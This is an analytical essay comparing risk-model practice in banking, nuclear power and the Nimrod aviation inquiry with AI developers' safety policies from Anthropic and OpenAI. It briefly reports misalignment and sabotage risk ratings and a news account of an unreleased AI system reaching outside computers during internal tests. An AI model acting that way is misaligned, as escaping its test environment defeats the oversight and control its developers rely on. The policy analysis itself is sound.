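The incentive arguments apply to AI with little change. Like a bank, an AI developer supplies the risk estimate that others use to judge it. A low estimate can spare the developer delays and the expense of stronger safeguards, much as a low estimated probability of default lets a bank hold less capital. A risk model that exists only for publication can also become outdated without anyone noticing, and this can happen faster than in banking if the AI system changes every few months.

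An AI developer has far fewer events than a bank against which to check its risk estimates. A bank with 10,000 loans and a reported default probability of 1% expects 100 defaults a year. If the true probability is 1.5%, it will see about 150. If defaults were independent, the number would normally vary by only about 10 from year to year, so a single year of data would reveal the error. Real defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the test weaker, but a few years of data would be enough. The developer in the earlier example would, by its own estimate, wait an average of fifty years for one added incident. The German banks' estimates stayed too low for years even though the banks had defaults to count. A similar error in an estimate of catastrophic risk could last much longer.

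Banking has a small area in which outcomes are almost as scarce. Banks must estimate the loss from defaults among their trading positions that they would expect to exceed in only one year in a thousand. The Basel Committee concedes that standard backtesting cannot validate such a model. It tells banks to rely more on stress tests, scenarios that go beyond the historical record, and checks of how much the answer changes when an assumption does. To keep inputs consistent, it also requires a bank that already has approved default probabilities from its lending business to use them here, and to rank its preferred sources so that it cannot pick whichever figure suits it. Rules about where inputs come from are among the few controls left when nobody can check the result against events. AI developers may be able to adopt similar rules. They may also be able to compare two risk models' outputs day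 by day, which doesn't require a catastrophe.

Two other differences make the use test weaker for AI than for banks. A bank that underestimates a borrower's risk loses its own money, usually within a few years, and the Committee's argument depends on that loss. Most of the harm from a catastrophic misuse of an AI system would fall on people outside the company, so a release team could use too low an estimate every day without ever suffering for it. Outsiders also have fewer estimates to compare. Plosser and Santos could compare up to 15 banks because those banks lent to the same borrowers, but AI developers mostly assess their own systems, so an outsider seldom has a second estimate of the same risk.

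## How do nuclear power and aviation tie the safety case to daily operation?

Nuclear operators are closer to AI developers than banks are in that they hardly ever see the event they most want to prevent. Most reactors run for decades without core damage, so engineers cannot estimate its probability by counting cases. Instead, they count smaller failures, such as pumps that do not start, and calculate how these could combine to cause it.

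### Calculating the risk of a reactor

Americans call this calculation probabilistic risk assessment, and most other countries call it probabilistic safety assessment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes international safety standards for nuclear plants, divides it into three levels in *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024). The main result of Level 1 is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents a year that damage the reactor's fuel. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would then escape and how often, and Level 3 estimates the effects on people and land.

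Analysts begin with an event that disturbs the plant and work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core was damaged. Take an invented plant that loses power from the grid once in ten years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and each fails on 1 occasion in 100. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to restore power, and in 3 cases out of 10 they are too late. The core damage frequency from this sequence is

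0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.000003

a year, or 3 in a million. A full assessment adds up many such sequences, including those that begin with fires, floods, earthquakes or human error.

The multiplication assumes that the diesels fail independently. If they share a fuel tank, and bad fuel stops both once every 1,000 times they are needed, that adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.00003 a year, ten times the original figure. The IAEA noted in *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999) that some early assessments left out such common causes altogether.

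### Keeping the assessment up to date

An assessment describes the plant as it was when the analysts finished. The operators then replace pumps, rewrite procedures and learn how often parts actually fail. Analysts keep revising a *living* assessment to match the plant. Under the IAEA's 1999 definition, they must also be able to trace every part of it to plant documents or a written assumption. Otherwise, an engineer who replaces the diesel generators' shared fuel tank with separate ones cannot find the calculations that assumed a shared tank.

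The same report rejects continuous updating as impractical. Instead, analysts review each modification and decide whether it affects the assessment, and if so whether the update can wait. They log even the changes that seem unimportant, because several together may justify an update. The IAEA suggests completing this first review within a year of each modification. It also suggests auditing the process every three years and formally revising the assessment at that time, even if no single change has required it.

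This takes a lot of work. The IAEA estimated that a first Level 1 assessment, covering only full-power operation, would require 96 to 200 person-months. Maintaining it takes at least one dedicated engineer at the plant, supported by a team elsewhere, or perhaps four to seven experts if the operator does most of the work itself. The IAEA also warned that if plant staff have little part in developing the assessment, the company may see it as a tool for researchers or the regulator. Banking supervisors had the same worry about risk estimates that banks produced only to satisfy them.

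### From a yearly average to the plant as it is now

Even an up-to-date assessment normally gives the average risk over a year. A shift supervisor who wants to send a diesel generator for repair needs to know the risk while that generator is out of service. Software called a *risk monitor* calculates this. The first monitors went into operation in 1988, and by the end of 2003 there were more than 110 worldwide, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005). Chen, He and colleagues (2024) describe a Chinese plant where the monitor reads equipment status from the plant's information systems and uses the living assessment to recalculate the risk. The *CRM Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, explains that American operators have to assess the risk before they take components out of service for maintenance.

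According to the IAEA's 1999 report, the monitor "is based on, and is consistent with," the living assessment, and analysts should update both equally often. Updating means revising the equations and data. Entering into the monitor that diesel generator A is out for maintenance is *reconfiguration*, which operators may do every day. These documents are guidance, and the IAEA's safety standards do not bind its member states, though many base their regulations on them.

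A copy of the assessment would not work as a monitor, and the 2024 guide from the IAEA describes what analysts have to change. The first change is from averages to current conditions. A yearly average can allow for repairs by treating diesel A as slightly less reliable all year. In the monitor, A is either available or not. When it is not, its chance of failure goes from 0.01 to 1, and the sequence above becomes

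0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0003

a year, a hundred times the earlier figure. Weather matters too: the risk from heavy snow belongs in the yearly average but not in the monitor's result for July.

Analysts also have to remove shortcuts that are harmless when the model only calculates average risk. The 1999 report gives the example of reactors with three steam generators, any of which can have a tube burst. To save work, analysts commonly assigned all the bursts to one generator. If each generator has one burst in 1,000 years, the model assigns three to generator A and none to the others, which keeps the total correct. But when staff disable a valve that protects generator B, the monitor shows no added risk from a burst there, and for the same work on A it shows three times the actual added risk.

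Finally, the analysts compare the monitor with the base assessment. The IAEA recommends checking thoroughly enough to be highly confident that the monitor's results are "the same as, or equivalent to," those of the base assessment for all likely plant configurations. In the example, an analyst could set diesel A to failed in both models and see whether each gives 0.0003. This is the second grade of consistency, a common core with documented adjustments, plus a comparison of outputs like the one banks run for their trading desks.

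Many of the people who use the monitor are not risk analysts, and most monitors show them the level of risk as a colour. This puts them in the same position as the release committee that knew only its 5% rule. The IAEA deals with this partly by limiting what each user may change based on their expertise, and partly by asking that users know what the monitor leaves out. If the monitor does not cover fires, for instance, they should not use it to decide whether to disconnect a fire pump.

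### Which changes an operator may make alone

Maintenance takes equipment out of service temporarily, but operators also make lasting changes to a plant. In the United States, a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, governs these changes. It refers to the plant's *safety analysis report*, which plays much the same part as a safety case and describes the equipment, the procedures and the calculations showing that the safety systems will do their job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, lets an operator depart from what the report describes without permission if the change does not require an amendment to the *technical specifications*, the operating limits written into the licence, and does not meet any of the rule's eight criteria.

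The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, lists the criteria for when an operator needs permission to make a change under *Changes, tests, and experiments*. Four cover changes that more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another covers changes that exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal casing of the fuel.

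The last criterion applies to the calculation rather than the plant. An operator needs approval before making a "departure from a method of evaluation" that the report describes. Suppose the method in the report predicts that the fuel casing would reach 1,150 degrees in a certain accident, and the limit is 1,200. The operator wants to fit a weaker emergency pump, which would raise the predicted temperature to 1,230. A newer method predicts 1,130 with the weaker pump. If the operator could switch methods without approval, the weaker pump would pass even though nothing at the plant had become safer.

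The newer method may well be more accurate, and the rule does not forbid it. An operator can switch to another method if the NRC has already approved it for the intended use. It can also adjust parts of the existing method without asking if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious. But it cannot gain room for changes by calculating differently without NRC approval. A bank gains room in much the same way when it lowers its capital requirement by choosing another statistical method.

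The rule dates from 1962. According to *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments*, by the 1990s the NRC had found problems with how operators kept their plants in line with their safety analysis reports, and it decided that the rule needed to be clearer. The old wording also made operators apply for permission for many changes that had little or no effect on safety, so the 1999 revision allows minimal increases in risk without approval. Operators must write down why each change needed no approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

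A weakness of this arrangement is that minimal increases in risk could add up. Under the eCFR text, earlier changes count as part of the report, so an operator compares each new change with a plant that may already be slightly riskier than the one the NRC licensed. A living assessment can reveal this because it recalculates the total risk.

### How long may a safety component stay out of service?

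When a safety component breaks, the operator has to repair it or take further action, such as shutting down the reactor, within a *completion time* set by the technical specifications. These times have typically come from engineering judgement. American operators can now apply to use a *risk-informed completion time*, which they calculate from the state of the plant and which can be longer. There is a template for such applications, *License Amendment Request for Adoption of TSTF-505, Revision 1*, in which operators describe how they update their risk assessment and what the model used for daily configurations contains.

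The method comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, whose guideline is *Risk Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 4b* (2012), known as NEI 06-09. It limits the core-damage probability that a fault may add during the repair to 1 in 100,000. In the invented plant, a broken diesel raises the core damage frequency from 0.000003 to 0.0003 a year, so it adds about 3 in 10,000 a year. The time allowed is

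0.00001 / 0.0003 = 1/30 of a year,

or about 12 days.

Now suppose that the monitor no longer matches the living assessment. After a drill, the analysts corrected the assessment to show that the staff fail to restore power in 3 cases out of 10, but nobody corrected the monitor, which still uses 1.5 out of 10. The monitor therefore calculates an added risk of 0.00015 a year, half the true figure, and allows about 24 days. Over those 24 days the true added probability reaches about 2 in 100,000, twice the limit, even though the operators follow the procedure exactly and the monitor never shows more than 1 in 100,000.

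The NRC checks for this kind of error. Under a procedure issued in September 2026, its inspectors are to verify that such calculations rest on a risk model that reflects the plant's actual design. If an operator has underestimated the risk, the NRC measures the error as a "deficit" in the added core-damage probability. After 24 days in the example, the true added probability is 2 in 100,000 and the monitor shows 1 in 100,000, so the deficit is 1 in 100,000. An underestimate can become a formal inspection finding, which gives the operator a reason to keep its daily model accurate even without an accident. Loan losses give banks some of the same incentive, and where losses are too rare to do this, inspections can partly take their place.

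The guideline also sets a *backstop* of 30 days, which applies whatever the calculation gives. If the monitor understated the added risk by a factor of four, the calculation would allow about 49 days, and the true added probability would reach 4 in 100,000. The backstop would end the period at 30 days, when the true added probability was about 2.5 in 100,000, which is still over the limit. Like the output floor for banks, the backstop limits the damage a wrong model can do but does not correct the model.

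The same error delays precautions during the repair. A draft of the guideline required operators to begin extra risk-management measures once a tenth of the calculated time had passed. NRC staff pointed out that with a 30-day allowance this meant waiting three days. In the example, the measures would begin after a little over a day under the correct model, but only after about two and a half days under the model that understates the risk by half.

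### The Nimrod safety case

These practices work only if people want to know whether the safety case is right. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

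Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct close to a fuel tank. The danger had built up in stages. The duct was part of the original design, engineers connected an extra cooling system to it in 1979, and a permanent refuelling modification followed in 1989. A rule like 50.59 would have required the engineers to ask whether each change could cause a new type of accident. The safety case was a later chance to notice the combined danger, and Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to prevent the loss.

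He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. When it handed the work over in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading the reports. The ministry's project team then classified the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft as tolerable. In November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely, but nobody used the incident to re-examine the case properly.

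The safety case and the decision to keep flying were consistent only in their verdict that the aircraft was safe. That verdict came first, and a document meant to confirm that the fleet could fly was unlikely to lead anyone to ground it. In nuclear power, the IAEA guards against part of this problem by requiring operators to have their safety assessments independently verified before using them or sending them to the regulator. An independent adviser who does not read the reports would meet this requirement formally without verifying the assessment.

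Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to turn attention from proving safety to finding danger. He wanted them to be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who operate and know the aircraft, not outside contractors, to write them. He also called for an independent regulator of military airworthiness. The IAEA's 1999 report shows how brevity can coexist with the traceability that a living assessment needs, since it calls for both a summary for general readers and detailed files for analysts. Haddon-Cave's investigation shows in detail how three organisations could each sign for a document without anyone checking that it was right, though a single crash investigation cannot show how often bad safety cases lead to accidents.

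### What AI developers could copy

AI developers can adopt much of the nuclear practice without estimating probabilities. A developer that gives its AI system a web browser can log the change, check it against each assumption the safety case depends on, and decide whether the case needs an update before release. Engineers who know the system can write the case themselves, as Haddon-Cave wanted for aircraft. A developer can also easily copy the backstop by ruling, for example, that no safety filter may be out of service for more than four hours, whatever the calculated risk.

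The rule on evaluation methods may be the most useful to copy. Suppose a developer releases a new version of its system and reports that the risk of misuse has fallen from 0.04 to 0.02 added incidents a year. If it changed its estimation method at the same time, nobody outside can tell whether the system became safer. Running the old method on the new version would settle this. If the result is still 0.04, the reported drop came from the change in method, and a reviewer can examine that change.

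The risk monitor is much harder to transfer to AI. It works because engineers designed the reactor from separate parts, know what each part does and have records of how often similar parts fail. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such design to work from, because training fits the network's internal structure to data. A network's behaviour in the laboratory is also a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A developer could still build a rough monitor for the safeguards around the network, which people did design. In the misuse example from the first section, 2% of attempts get past the safeguards. If red-teamers had already measured that 10% get past when one filter is down, the developer could recalculate the risk as soon as that filter failed and get 200 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.1 added incidents a year.

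Even that figure could be badly wrong, because criminals who hear that a filter is down may well make more attempts. If attempts rise from 200 to 600 a year, the true figure is 0.3, not 0.1. The power grid, by contrast, does not fail more often because a backup diesel generator is under repair. The IAEA's 2024 guide excludes malicious acts, but they are among the main risks an AI developer has to model.

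The nuclear timetable would also have to be much shorter for AI. Waiting a year before anyone assesses a modification is tolerable at a plant that changes slowly over decades. AI developers may release several new versions in a year, so even if they update their safety cases during operation, the first version could be out of use before anyone has assessed the first change to it.

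## What do AI developers' policies and the law require?

AI developers have mostly written their own rules, whereas a nuclear operator follows a regulator's. The developers' rules are in their safety frameworks, also called frontier safety policies. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of such policies to its own 2023 proposal. Whether a policy ties release decisions to a risk model depends on where the developer states the risk, who decides on release and by what standard, and whether the policy requires the decision to follow the stated risk.

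### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, published its first policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework in effect from 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed system and any internal system that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. For each way the systems could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic must set out its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It must then explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits".

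The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), states the risks in words. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low". It rates the risks from sabotage by an AI system and from help with known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from help with novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Such words can honestly express a rough judgement, but if a red team later finds that twice as many attacks get past the safeguards, nobody can calculate whether the risk is still "very low".

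Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the reasoning easier to follow, at least for misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the threat modelling is sufficient. This structure is close to a safety case, and a reader who doubts one claim can see what depends on it.

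Anthropic's own experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any deployment or development plans that follow from it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Because the same two people approve the report and the plans, they almost certainly know what the report contains, but they ordinarily don't have to convince anyone else that either is adequate.

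Anthropic makes most of its releases between risk reports. It has to publish a new risk analysis for one of these public releases only if it judges the system significantly more capable than all those it has already analysed. It also publishes a system card with each release, which describes the system and its test results. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments". For a modest upgrade, the latest assessment may be several months old, and the officer has to judge whether it still applies.

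The policy links the risk report to later practice mainly through a promise about safeguards. Anthropic will either stick to the safeguards as the report describes them or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next risk report. The company should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

The "or" makes this promise much weaker than the nuclear rule on changes. Suppose a risk report describes a filter that lets 2% of misuse attempts through, and two weeks later engineers loosen it because it keeps blocking legitimate chemists, so 6% get through. In the earlier example, this takes the estimate over the limit. A nuclear operator would need permission before making a comparable change. Anthropic would have to try not to make the change permanent, but the promise doesn't forbid it, and the public might not learn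 of it for almost six months. This is the second grade of consistency, except that the developer may document its adjustments after the fact. The promise also covers only safeguards, so a doubling in the number of attackers would not trigger it.

Anthropic has added some checks. Each risk report must review decisions made since the previous report to deploy certain systems internally, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could determine whether the chief executive signed the risk report, but probably not whether the report affected any decision.

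### A threshold that was met and not met

Anthropic's policy also contains capability thresholds. One concerns AI systems that speed up AI research so much that other dangers develop very quickly. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one year, with automation as a plausible main cause. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at this doubled pace multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

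In November 2026, three documents issued within a week differed on whether this threshold had been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the systems of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those systems had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this system had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had determined the threshold was met.

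*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the card and the filing and points out that both can be true. The card concerns one AI system, while the filing is based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future systems. The policy allows for this because it counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. But consistency in the third sense means making the same assumptions about the system, so it is only possible if both statements are about the same system.

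The difference could affect what Anthropic has to do. Its policy requires an outside review whenever a risk report covers a system that crosses this threshold and the public version omits important information. The wording leaves unclear whether this requirement takes effect when Anthropic concludes that it has met the threshold based on systems it has not yet built. METR's review also shows that a threshold and a risk estimate can lead to different decisions. Someone using the threshold might already have asked for stronger precautions in July, even if the estimated risk alone might not have led them to do so.

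According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic is considering another update to its policy to keep people in charge of building its most advanced systems. The company does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two overlapping policies, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it published the latter in May 2026, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal obligations. It serves as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and as a public summary of the one required by the European Union's Code of Practice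 for general-purpose AI.

Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports the risk for each AI system rather than for the whole company. It considers risks of severe harm, including a system materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its staff estimate the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI is still developing a method for assessing the risk of harmful manipulation of people, for which it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand.

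These estimates are not direct inputs to a release rule. For each risk, OpenAI sorts systems into three tiers according to what they can do. A system in the second biological and chemical tier, for instance, can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Tests measure proxies for these abilities. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score does not prove that the system has reached it. The final determination therefore reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

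A reader cannot work backwards through these steps, as they could from the committee's 5% in the earlier example, because OpenAI's framework gives neither the probabilities nor a numerical limit for acceptable risk. The company does lean towards caution when applying the tiers. It treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a system can do, and it has treated some systems as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

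Under the framework, if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that reduce the risk enough. The rule makes no exception for benefits or for what competitors do. The framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision, but it says that a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and that the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees these risks for EU purposes.

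OpenAI also has to record why it considers the risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Listing these conditions amounts to listing the justification's load-bearing assumptions. In the earlier example, the record might note that the justification fails if attempts rise above 500 a year, because 500 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.05. A monitoring team could use the 500 limit directly. The framework doesn't expressly assign anyone to watch for such conditions, but OpenAI could easily do so.

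### When the report has to change

For systems subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". Its three examples are further training that materially changes what the system can do, new uses or connections to other products that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. The company completes a new risk assessment before revising the report.

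For its most capable systems, it also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It considers an update unnecessary if the system's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable system is due in less than a month, or the system counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix of the Code of Practice.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is too broad on its own. If attempts at misuse rise from 200 to 600 a year while the AI system stays the same, the estimate triples and passes the limit, but the six-monthly check would not require an update. The general duty would require one, because the increase undermines the reason for accepting the risk. However, that duty depends on somebody noticing the increase, and the exception means nobody has to look for it at the six-monthly check.

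OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased AI system reached outside computers during internal tests. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

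### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and its Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond them. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic similarly uses other documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it declines to adopt any law's definition of catastrophic risk for that policy.

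The definitions can differ widely. An incident that killed 60 people would count under OpenAI's legal framework. Anthropic's policy is about the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and 60 deaths would fall far short of that. So a company can have one risk model for its regulators and another for its own policy without trying to mislead anyone, because the two cover different events. Banking supervisors would ask the company to document the difference and show that it is reasonable. An AI developer could do this by listing the scenarios that count under only one definition and stating which definition its release decisions follow.

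OpenAI's account of its legal duties also shows how much the company still decides. OpenAI drew up the tiers, chooses the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it finds that it has not adhered to the EU Code, it will write a plan to correct this. A bank has less freedom because its regulator supplies the capital formula.

In an Oxford-led review, Ziosi and colleagues look for open problems in AI risk management, including in risk acceptance and deployment decisions. They sort the problems into those where experts lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but developers have not done it. The question of how much risk is acceptable seems to belong to the first group. Under established standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, before it analyses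 the risk. A developer that judges risk holistically after seeing the test results has more freedom than this sequence is meant to allow.

The review also points out that the standards define risk in two ways. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, for product safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, which resembles the first approach, while OpenAI's acceptance rule resembles the second. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for advanced AI because protecting people is the main objective. An organisation can reasonably count opportunities when it bears most of the losses itself, but other people would bear most of the losses from an AI catastrophe.

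### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer that considers benefits can also consider *marginal risk*, the risk that its AI systems add to what other developers' systems already cause. In its February report, Anthropic contrasts this with *absolute risk*, which it defines as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar systems and practices. Anthropic's policy also uses "absolute risk" in a second sense, for the risk that remains after a developer's own safeguards.

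These measures can differ widely. For example, five developers might have equally capable AI systems and equally good safeguards. If criminals make 200 attempts a year, 40 on each system, and each attempt adds 0.0004 incidents on average, the systems together add 200 × 0.0004 = 0.08 incidents a year. If society would tolerate 0.05, that total is too high, but each developer's own system adds only 40 × 0.0004 = 0.016, which is below the limit. If one developer withdrew its system, its 40 criminals would use the other four and the total would still be 0.08, so its marginal risk is zero. Each of the five could truthfully say that withdrawing its system would not reduce incidents, even though the total is above the limit.

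If all five halved the share of attempts that get past their safeguards, the total would fall to 0.04. But if only one did so, criminals could move to the others and the improvement would achieve little. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says it is why it rewrote its policy. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its own systems to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, they would lose the ability to do safety research and leave the careless ones to set the pace.

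Both companies avoid one version of the problem by comparing new systems with a fixed past baseline. OpenAI's second biological and chemical tier measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI of 2023. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 1.4% with AI systems already on the market and 1.5% with the new system. The new system adds 0.5 percentage points to the 2021 baseline but only 0.1 to the current market's. If every developer used the current market as its baseline, a series of small increases could add up to a large risk that no single release had caused, as can happen with small changes at a nuclear plant.

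Anthropic's policy still allows a decision to continue to rest on marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, its risk report must compare its systems and safeguards with competitors' and explain how this affected the assessment. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

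These conditions are sensible, and they put the additional considerations on record. But they set no threshold for how much benefit justifies a given level of risk, or for how far behind a competitor has to be before its conduct stops mattering, so two people could agree on every fact in the report and reach opposite decisions.

The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means that a system has crossed the threshold for automated research.

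| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable system, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a system, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
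| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Suppose the company's estimate for a highly capable system is 0.08, which is over the limit, and it cannot yet argue convincingly that the risk is contained. If it has a clear lead, it has to wait. If a careless competitor then catches up, the commitment to wait ends even though the system and the estimate have not changed, so a safety case about the system alone could not be used to explain the difference. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

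### The dispute over competitors and benefits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a broader justification in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers' choices determine how large the risks are, so a careful developer can make the whole industry safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top". As evidence, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

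The February risk report makes a related argument, concluding that Anthropic's activities pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and the activities keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as making risk-reducing practices practical and informing the world about AI. Much of the benefit therefore comes from Anthropic remaining among the leading developers, and not only from what any one AI system does for its users.

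This argument fits badly with a simple calculation of marginal risk. The policy defines marginal risk relative to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, which treats competitors' behaviour as given. If Anthropic can persuade competitors to adopt better safeguards, their risks are not unavoidable. Its releases may also push them to move faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence but also accelerates the field. In the example with five developers, the marginal risk was zero only because nobody except the criminals reacted to a withdrawal. If a release led the other four developers to hurry and let twice as many attempts through, the total would rise from 0.08 to about 0.14, and most of the increase would appear in other companies' figures.

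The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection without the arithmetic. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and that if even the best current safety practice is inadequate, the safety gains don't make up for the faster race. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it works less well. On the story about recruits, thezvi worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear and so mislead its competitors about what attracts staff. Amodei's evidence is that he, as an insider, saw other companies take an interest, which doesn't show how much their safeguards improved or how much faster they moved.

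Other defenders of the new policy emphasise honesty. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, competitors' conduct was already part of the decision, and the rewrite made this easier to see. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, likewise considers it better in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* to be open about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

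When a developer openly bases its decision on what its competitors are doing, critics can examine that argument. If it instead published an absolute limit but privately decided by looking at its competitors, its safety case would play no part in the decision. Publishing the argument protects the public better only if somebody can reject it, and under Anthropic's policy only people within its own governance can do that.

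Amodei now wants legislation to go further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his proposals would require developers to assess the risk before training or internally deploying advanced AI systems. Independent testers would examine the systems, and the government could block those it considered unsafe. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before proceeding, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new system to build its successor. If all developers faced the same limits, none could justify a risky release by pointing to a domestic competitor that had ignored them.

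Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would take the decision away from American developers, but it would not by itself stop developers in other countries. Amodei relies on that part of the marginal-risk argument when he warns about authoritarian states.

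## How do gaps arise between the risk report and what the developer does?

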